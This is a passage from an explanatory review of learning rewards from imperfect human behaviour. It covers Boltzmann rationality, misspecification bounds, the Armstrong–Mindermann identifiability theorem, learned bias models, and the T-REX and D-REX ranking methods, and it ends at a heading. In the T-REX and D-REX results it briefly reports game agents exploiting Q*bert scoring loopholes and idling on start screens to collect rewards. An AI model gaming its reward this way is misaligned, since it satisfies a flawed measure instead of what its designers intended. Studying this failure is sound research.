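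Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of to separate sequences of actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. In effect, a person makes one noisy choice of how to behave and then sticks to it. Each action she takes is evidence about which policy she has, so the AI can learn her habits as it watches. In games lasting less than three minutes, this model predicted people's actions nearly as well as a network that had trained on many recordings of human play.

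The model can account for a repeated mistake, but it still assumes that people's policies are close to optimal overall. It was also given the reward function. Without it, route A could reflect a preference for the scenery instead of a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning too, but they left this for later work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour even with the right reward function, it will be impossible to infer the reward from their behaviour.

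### Which departures the model tolerates

That conclusion may be too strong, since an AI can get the probabilities wrong and still learn which action is best. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly when this happens. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The proofs assume that the AI has unlimited data and finds a reward function that fits the data perfectly under the Boltzmann model, even though the person behaves in some other way.

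| What the learned reward function should get right | What must be true of the person |
|---|---|
| Which policies are best | In every situation, the best action is the one she takes most often |
| The order of all policies from best to worst | She is exactly Boltzmann-rational, though β may differ from the AI's assumption |

The first condition is fairly lenient, since she can make mistakes in any proportions as long as she chooses each inferior action less often than the best one. Voting requires the same competence in pure imitation. The student fails the condition because she chooses television most often, and so do the Overcooked players who kept repeating the same inferior action.

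The second condition matters when the AI can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. It also matters when the AI must weigh a small chance of one outcome against a large chance of another, because it then needs to know how much better one outcome is as well as which is better.

Neither guarantee holds if the AI is wrong about the person's discount factor or about what she expects her actions to do. Skalse and Abate call the result for discounting surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The model that assumes people always act optimally is even less robust, and fails if people depart from it at all.

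The first guarantee also has limited use, because if the best action is already the most common one in every situation, an AI could do equally well by copying the most common action. Reward learning should have an advantage over copying when circumstances change, but Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policies once actions have different consequences. This is true even if the error model is correct, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. These proofs allow reward functions of any form. The guarantees may hold if designers consider only simple reward functions, such as weighted sums of a few features, as they often do.

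The results also count a reward function as a failure even if it leads to only a slightly worse policy. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how large the error can be. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, there is always some possible person who differs only slightly from the AI's model but leads the AI to infer a badly wrong reward function. This person is contrived, however, because she behaves strangely at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe.

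Their second result rules out such people by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the average distance between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the AI assumes, and c measures how sharply her choices depend on θ. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so steady improvements to the error model should help.

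Hong and colleagues tested whether this holds for people by having ten people land a simulated spacecraft while an AI tried to work out from their flying where the landing pad was. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which would mislead an observer who took them for skilled pilots. As the researchers gradually replaced the AI's assumption of near-perfect flying with a model of how the players really flew, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But the researchers could build that model only because they had recordings of the players in a game where the true target was known.

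### Adjusting β to fit people

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula and measure β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first give people a known reward function to pursue, such as points for crossing squares of certain colours. They then choose the β that best explains people's mistakes and use it to learn unknown reward functions.

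The parameter β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Researchers have found that setting it too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose someone chooses between two options and picks the one whose reward is lower by 2. This mistake has a probability of 12 percent at β = 1 but less than 0.005 percent at β = 5, so an AI that assumes β = 5 would nearly rule out the true reward function after seeing it once. Setting β too low only makes the AI learn more slowly.

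Ghosal and colleagues also tested simulated people whose biases didn't fit the formula for any β. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with those who cared only about the most intense moment, though an AI with the correct model of the bias often did far better. With optimistic people, a fitted β was no better than the default of 1. One reason is that the best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured in one task did not carry over to the next.

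Fitting β can show how far the AI should trust someone, but a positive β can never reverse a preference. If the researchers tested the student on choices whose true values they knew, they would find that she usually picks the worse option. The best-fitting non-negative β would then be 0, and the AI would learn nothing from her. That is better than learning the opposite of the truth, but it doesn't help the AI outperform her.

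Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Using the fitted β improved what the AI learned from their steering but made little difference to what it learned from their comparisons, because the participants compared routes almost perfectly. With so few people and such a simple task, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the same person's β can differ greatly between doing a task and judging how well it was done.

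A single β for all of someone's judgements also treats her as equally reliable on every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model estimates the probability D that the answer an evaluator chose reflects such a bias. The comparison then receives the value

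β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. Answers that look biased get a β near 0 and barely influence the training. An evaluator who avoids the trap gets a β near 1 on the same question.

The researchers took thousands of questions that tend to trigger biases and simulated evaluators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, a language model gave the correct answer 42 percent of the time. After training with a fixed β, it was correct about 2 percent of the time at each of the four values they tried. With a separate β for each comparison, it was correct 68 percent of the time.

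This improvement depends on how well the language model detects bias. For the 21 types of bias it recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used some questions with known answers to set k and t, and 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the language model where it was consistently wrong. So the method can keep an AI from being misled by evaluators who are usually wrong, but only if something else can recognise their mistakes.

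### How much of this rests on real people?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that how people give feedback depends on who they are, the setting, and changes in their knowledge and energy over time. A doctor, for example, may check an AI's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. They say the simple models persist because unbiased feedback makes learning much easier. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate replacement, since creating one would require answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

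Researchers still regularly use the Boltzmann formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to interpret human feedback, and *MAVRL* (2026) uses it to simulate human demonstrations. When the same formula produces the behaviour and interprets it, an experiment can show that a method recovers the reward function if people err as assumed, but not whether people do err that way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also simulates the noise in its feedback, and calls for human-subject studies to find realistic values.

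*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own experiment, participants rated examples of an agent's behaviour, and the AI learned a reward function from each participant's ratings. The method coped with the variability of real ratings, but participants often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar task scores. Under the Boltzmann model, an AI that took the task score as the participants' goal would have to treat those differences as random mistakes. But the differences may equally reflect things participants cared about that the score left out.

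## Can an AI learn how people err instead of assuming it?

For every error model in the previous section, researchers decided in advance what kind of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI cannot work this out from behaviour alone, even if it watches people for a long time and searches for the combination of wishes and mistakes that best explains what they do.

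### Five explanations of the same meals

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all his reasoning, skill and biases. An AI that knows only his policy π has to find a pair for which

p(R) = π.

Suppose Ben eats salad at lunch and crisps in the evening, though he could have either both times. Most people would guess that he wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation when he is tired. The first row of the table shows this guess, and the other rows show alternatives.

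| Explanation | What he wants at lunch | What he wants in the evening | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Salad | Salad | Takes what he wants at lunch, and crisps in the evening regardless |
| Fully rational | Salad | Crisps | Always takes what he wants most |
| Fully anti-rational | Crisps | Salad | Always takes what he wants least |
| Indifferent | Either | Either | Follows a fixed routine |
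| Weak-willed, reversed | Crisps | Crisps | Takes what he wants least at lunch, and crisps in the evening regardless |

All five explanations predict Ben's meals perfectly. Together they cover every combination of preferences he could have between the two foods at each meal, so his behaviour doesn't rule any out. But an AI choosing his food would serve salad twice under the first explanation and crisps twice under the last.

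Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically for any behaviour. In the rational explanation, whatever the person does in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. In the anti-rational one, those rewards are negated and the person seeks the lowest. The indifferent planner returns the person's policy π whatever the reward function is. The theorem follows directly from this planner, since it makes any reward function compatible with the behaviour.

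More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the AI knows what Ben would do in every possible situation. If people always acted optimally, an AI could narrow down their wishes by watching them in enough different environments. When their rationality is also unknown, each new environment only adds more behavior to explain, without narrowing down what they want.

The AI can't guarantee a small loss by being cautious either. If each wrong meal counts as a loss of 1 for Ben, the worst possible AI loses him 2 a day. An AI that tosses a coin before each meal loses him 1 a day on average, whichever foods he prefers, and no other way of choosing can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

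### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Applying the planner to the reward function in any correct pair gives the policy in one easy step, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy and a few short instructions, such as "he wants whatever he does", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

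Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and adds only two minus signs. An AI that prefers simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite by simplicity alone.

The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must specify the size of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour would include all those prices, but someone would still have to decide which price reflected what the chocolate was worth to the buyer.

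Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision might help an AI distinguish their goals from their mistakes. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could read which calculation she made, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

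Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This agrees with Christiano's argument that the outcome depends on the error model, but it leaves open how much an AI has to assume.

### Learning a bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network planner that takes a map and a reward function and predicts how a person would move. Once the network has learned how someone plans, the AI holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the predicted moves match the person's actual moves.

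The researchers had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This was not enough, because the reversed explanation also fits every task, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the AI the person's goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it none of the goals but assumed that people are close to optimal, so the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted to the person.

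They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around small grids. One acted optimally, and five had biases, such as giving in to nearby temptations or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were the same people with random mistakes added. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that an AI would earn by planning perfectly for the reward function it had inferred.

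| How the AI modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from optimal behaviour | 86% |
| Learned the planner with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the simulated person was optimal, this network predicted moves on new grids with 72 percent accuracy, against 60 to 64 percent for the others, yet it had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted.

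Learning the planner also reduced accuracy, because a neural network plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues compared it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour. For all six people who made no random slips, the exact planner scored higher than the network trained on known goals (88 to 99 percent against 81 to 92 percent), even though five of the six were biased. But random slips sharply lowered the exact planner's score, to 9 percent for the person who had no other fault. Its average over all 12 people was 72 percent.

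Better networks could make approximate planning less of a problem, but the assumptions would remain. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people may have habits specific to one kind of task. Assuming near-optimal behaviour also rules out the tasks that people do badly, where an AI could improve on people the most. Giving the AI some of the people's goals avoids that restriction, but somebody has to know those goals first.

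### Inferring goals from plans that fail

Another approach is to assume a reason for people's mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people try to reach their goals but can't think very far ahead.

Their simulated person considers a limited number of future situations, picks a promising one and heads for it. She plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one round of planning to the next. The search is random too, and the probability that she explores situation s on the way to goal g is proportional to

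exp(−f(s, g)/κ),

where f is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and κ sets how random the search is. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but here it applies to what she thinks about. Once she has a plan, she follows it faithfully, so one oversight can produce a long series of bad moves.

In one test, a player in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, without noticing that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but the AI still infers that she wanted it. It rules out the red gem when she walks past the door leading to it, and settles on the blue one when she unlocks her door.

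Eight people watched ten such recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans, and estimated throughout each game which gem the player wanted. Their estimates correlated at 0.89 with the AI's and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. The Boltzmann model did worse partly because it treats turning back as a plausible random slip, whereas people see it as a sign that the player has remembered something she needs.

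The researchers also tested their method on recordings of five people playing. After three quarters of each recording, the AI's top guess was the correct gem 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a second game, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, its top guess was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

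The method gets around the theorem because it considers only planners that try to reach their goals, and its short list includes only goals a player might plausibly have. This rules out an anti-rational player who hates blue gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that real people have an unlimited range of goals, many of which are only steps towards others.

People seem to make similar assumptions about one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18-month-old infants offered help to adults whose plans had failed. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to people who confuse their goal with a similar one or carry out an action wrongly. In two kinds of puzzle, the extended model explained people's guesses about others' goals better than the alternatives did. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often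 agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

This is good evidence that usable assumptions exist for simple goals, but agreement is weaker where people dispute what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that relied on human assumptions would have to choose which people's assumptions to use.

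### When a small error in the model does great damage

Any model of human error will be slightly wrong, even if it starts from good assumptions. The previous section described Hong and colleagues' limit on the resulting damage, and they also give an example of how severe that damage can be.

Suppose someone can set a dial to any number a between 0 and 1. Her reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so she likes low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she hugely overrates the settings in a tiny interval around 1. If the AI sees her choose 1 and assumes Boltzmann rationality, it infers that θ is near 1, which is as wrong as it can be. Narrowing the interval brings her overall choice probabilities as close as we like to the ones the AI assumes, but it also makes her less likely to pick a setting there, so the AI is very unlikely to see that choice.

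The limit on the damage holds only if choices respond smoothly to rewards, and this person's don't. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone moves up, that reward might be very low or very high for them, and a small error in the AI's model could switch its estimate from one extreme to the other.

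Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. If the AI is wrong only about how much a person discounts the future, Hong and colleagues show that

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

As before, D is the average distance between her real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the discount factor the AI assumes and γ* is the real one. With five actions and a largest reward of 1, D is at most about 3 if the AI assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and the real one is 0.4. With the same gap but values of 0.98 and 0.88, the limit rises to about 417. In the researchers' simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D, so it may be much smaller in practice than these limits suggest.

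Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward function. Hong and colleagues' result is more hopeful, partly because they assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. They also measure error in the numbers that define the reward function, and they concede that a small error there could lead to a much larger loss if an AI acted in an unfavourable environment.

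### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some human errors disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a theoretical paper by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, considers an AI that sees a person's actions but not the rewards she receives. One example is a film service whose user tries many genres before discovering she likes thrillers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that a person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An AI can then do well by repeating the person's most recent choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the AI's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). This bound guarantees only that the AI will do almost as well as the person. The AI can't infer the person's full reward function, because someone who watches only thrillers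 might dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally.

The second version assumes that she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula and that her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. If the AI knows β, it can infer how much more she likes one genre than another from how often she watches each. If her total error grows no faster than √T, the AI's average error per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The data still include her early experiments, but their influence fades.

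This assumes that people will become competent, instead of assuming that they already are. It suits someone who finds out after each film whether she enjoyed it, but not the student who chose television over studying, because her short-sightedness would not disappear with more evenings.

### Deciding which judgements to trust

Horter and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the person to improve. It uses a language model to detect bias and set β for each comparison. The middle row of the table shows the result from the previous section, and the other two rows show results from simulated evaluators who were less or more biased.

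| Biased to correct preferences | Correct answers with a fixed β | Correct answers with a separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 to 1 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 to 1 | 2% | 54% |

In the first row, evaluators prefer each answer equally often, so their preferences provide no information about which is correct. The extra accuracy must therefore come from the bias detector. On a separate set of pairs, the detector identified the more biased answer 82 percent of the time.

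The detector did not have to be very accurate to be useful. Horter and colleagues added random noise to its scores until it was right only 57 percent of the time. Its correct adjustments to β still outweighed its wrong ones by a ratio of 1.12, down from 1.84 without the noise. They calculated this from the β values and did not train new models at each level of noise.

In these experiments, the researchers treated one answer to each question as correct and counted a preference for the other as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they say they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That defence works for the puzzle about Linda the bank teller, where logic settles the answer, but it is less convincing when someone turns down an even chance of winning $110 or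 losing $100. She may be making a mistake, or she may mind losing money more than she enjoys winning it. Marking her choice as biased assumes that it is a mistake.

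## Can people who do a task badly still rank attempts at it?

An AI can correct people's mistakes only if something else can recognise them. Designers can avoid this requirement by asking people for judgements they are less likely to get wrong. Someone demonstrating a task has to find a good action at each moment and carry it out before knowing how things will end, whereas someone ranking two finished attempts only has to see which went better.

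The advantage of judging over doing depends on why people do the task badly. Slow hands or clumsy controls don't affect how well someone judges a recording. The people in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment steered imperfectly through a slippery grid but compared routes almost perfectly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports on two groups of 12 people who taught a robot. Those who chose between pairs of its movements rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for those who guided the robot by hand, and the researchers found no evidence that choosing took more mental effort. Judging afterwards may also remove temptation, so the student who watches television every evening might still rank a week of studying above a week of television.

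False beliefs impair both doing a task and ranking attempts at it. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will write that answer and also prefer it to "Harrisburg". A lack of skill impairs some rankings but not others. A chess beginner who overlooks the opponent's reply will misjudge a single move, but she can tell who won the game.

### How a ranking shows the direction of improvement

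Comparing two failed attempts can be informative, even if neither would make a good demonstration. In *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which people compare robots' attempts at household tasks, two robots failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver and received the same score for partial success. The evaluator still preferred one because it had at least put the cloth down near another object.

Suppose a person jumps one, two and three metres and ranks the longer jumps higher. A robot that imitates her will jump about two metres. Standard reward learning assumes her jumps are close to the best possible, so it looks for a reward function that rates all three highly. A reward function that fits her ranking must instead give more reward to longer jumps, and a robot that maximises it may jump five metres.

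However, the ranking would fit the goal "get as close as possible to three metres" equally well. If she had ranked soup with three grams of salt above soup with two, and two above one, thirty grams would still not make a better soup. The ranking shows which changes improved the attempts people have seen, but the AI has to assume how far that improvement continues.

### From rankings to a reward function

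Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. A neural network with adjustable numbers θ gives a reward r_θ(s) to each situation s. The predicted score of a whole attempt τ is the sum over the situations in it:

J_θ(τ) = Σ r_θ(s), for every s in τ.

To connect these scores to rankings, T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. The probability that an evaluator ranks attempt j above attempt i is

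P(j above i) = exp(J_θ(j)) / (exp(J_θ(i)) + exp(J_θ(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J_θ(j) − J_θ(i)))).

The rationality parameter β does not appear because the network can produce the same effect by making all its rewards larger or smaller.

Training looks for the θ that makes the evaluator's rankings most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. This gives the loss

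L(θ) = −Σ log P(j above i), summed over every pair in which j ranks above i.

If the network scores the better attempt 1 point higher, P is 73 percent and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the better attempt 1 point lower, P is 27 percent and the pair adds 1.31. Training raises the better attempt's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − P, so pairs in the wrong order have a strong influence and pairs that are clearly in the right order have almost none.

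For most of the Atari video games they tested, Brown and colleagues applied the method as follows:

1. They ranked 12 recordings of play from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
2. They cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings. Each clip inherited the rank of its recording, so some of these labels were wrong.
3. They trained the reward network on the clips, with the score and the number of lives hidden.
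4. A new agent practised for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward, with no more help from people.

The network must infer why one recording ranks above another. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks gone and its lowest to a screen with none gone. Brown and colleagues also made the inference easier by choosing clips from the better game that started no earlier than the clips from the worse one. This encouraged rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits games where players make steady progress.

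Learning from rankings still requires an assumption about people, which for T-REX is that evaluators usually put the better attempt first. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational person could put the worst attempt first, and T-REX would then learn the opposite of what she wants.

### What T-REX achieved

The table compares the best demonstration in each game with two agents trained with T-REX. One learned from rankings based on the true scores, and the other from rankings by crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). The agents' scores are averages over many plays.

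| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true rankings | Accuracy of crowdworkers' rankings | T-REX with crowdworkers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
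| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. An algorithm that imitated the same demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. The gain on Q*bert is misleading, because the learned reward function predicted true scores poorly there. The agent had found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained.

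These demonstrations were deliberately poor because they came from partly trained AI agents. The best Seaquest demonstration in an earlier experiment by other researchers scored 101,120, so 747 improves only on very weak play. Brown and colleagues trained three agents for each game and reported the best.

T-REX was also trained on recordings of human novices in five games, again ranked by true score. It beat the best human recording in three of them: Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360), which, like Hero, are maze games in which the player has to balance several objectives.

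The crowdworkers read a short description of each game's goal, then watched pairs of the AI agents' recordings. The researchers combined six labels for each pair by vote and dropped pairs with no clear winner. The paper's main text gives the rankings' accuracy as 63 to 88 percent, although the detailed results include 58.6 percent for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Accuracy alone did not determine success, since T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 63 percent and badly on Pong with 80 percent.

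People who had probably never mastered these games could rank attempts well enough to train a better player. But Brown and colleagues never combined human recordings with human rankings, and nobody measured how well the crowdworkers played, so the results don't directly compare people's ability to judge with their ability to play. Brown and colleagues expected people who had demonstrated the task to rank attempts more accurately than crowdworkers, some of whom may have clicked at random.

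T-REX also worked on simulated robots. The worst demonstrations for a robot called HalfCheetah covered a distance of about 13. T-REX reached 47 after learning from them, compared with 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. It had mostly learned a faster version of the demonstrators' crawl, but with better demonstrations it learned a near-optimal gait. This partly supports *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), which describes such methods as trying to recover near-optimal behaviour that they assume is already in the data. With another robot, Ant, T-REX reached only 7, while the better set of demonstrations reached 55.

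For these robots, the researchers could do without an evaluator. They ranked the recordings by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are better, and most results were comparable to those with true rankings.

### When can an AI be sure of doing better?

T-REX came without a theory of when it should work. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, supplied a sufficient condition. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Let J(π\*) be the true total reward of the best policy, J(D) the average true total of the demonstrations and γ the discount factor. The AI is certain to beat that average if

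J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any single situation. The other term, ε_Φ, is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the AI's policy and the best policy. It measures how well the AI has optimised its behaviour, but a bad reward function can also make it large.

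The proof shows that the AI's shortfall is at most the right side of the inequality. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that, the AI must perform better than the demonstrator.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so nobody can earn more than 100 in total. The best policy earns 90 and the demonstrator earns 60, a shortfall of 30. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, the second term is 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20, and the guarantee holds if ε_Φ is below 10. If the demonstrator earned 75, her shortfall would be 15, which is less than the second term, so there would be no guarantee.

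A worse demonstrator therefore makes the condition easier to meet, provided the AI can still learn an accurate reward function from her. Rankings help it learn one. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, a village road or a flooded track, and always takes the motorway. Her driving doesn't show which of the other two is better, so an AI that learns only from it has no reason to prefer the village road when the motorway closes. If she also ranked the three routes, the AI could learn that the village road is better than the track.

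In symbols, let Φᵢ be the total of each feature in attempt i and w the weights. A correct comparison that puts j above i rules out every w for which

w · (Φⱼ − Φᵢ) ≤ 0.

Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so ten comparisons would rule out about 99.9 percent of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that one attempt is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point, whereas people can compare any two attempts. Both results assume that the comparisons are correct.

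### Making rankings out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum also proposed D-REX, which needs no evaluator. It trains a network to imitate the demonstrator, then has this clone play games at different noise levels, where the noise level ε is the probability that the clone takes a random action. D-REX ranks the less noisy games above the noisier ones and passes the ranking to T-REX.

If the clone picks the best action with probability q and there are many actions to choose from, its share of wrong actions is about

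1 − q(1 − ε).

For q = 0.6, this is 40 percent without noise, 70 percent when half the actions are random, and 100 percent when all are. The calculation assumes that each situation has one best action and that q is the same everywhere.

D-REX requires very little human skill. The demonstrator must play better than random, and the clone must play worse as more noise is added. The researchers found that play did get almost steadily worse with noise in the games they tested. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this may not hold in more complex domains.

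D-REX can remove slips that resemble random actions, but systematic errors are a more serious problem because the method rewards whatever becomes rarer as noise increases. If a driver always brakes too late, so will her clone, and adding random actions will make late braking less frequent. Late braking will then be most common in the top-ranked drives, and the learned reward may favour it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Its scores were 77 and 418 percent higher on two simulated robots, and an average of 39 percent higher across the Atari games, excluding Q*bert. On Q*bert, the agent scored 22,544 against the best demonstration's 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. It did worse only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14.

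As with T-REX, the demonstrators were partly trained agents and the researchers reported the best of three runs. They also tested a much simpler reward of one point for every moment the game continued. Agents trained on this reward alone beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games, so some of the success required no understanding of what the demonstrator wanted. D-REX did better than this reward everywhere except Pong. For the Atari games, the researchers also added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last, because otherwise the agent sometimes stayed on the start screen to collect small rewards.

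Later work has kept the idea but rarely used people to test it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) generates its demonstrations, rankings and comparisons from the true reward function to save costs. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) retested T-REX on progressively worse sets of demonstrations. T-REX still beat the best demonstration at balancing a pole on a cart and did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah, but the paper's own method tended to do better in the other environments. The existing imitation methods used for comparison appeared unable to learn from people's demonstrations of a spacecraft landing.

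Designers could also replace rankings with the assumption that there is a known limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does.

### From games to summaries

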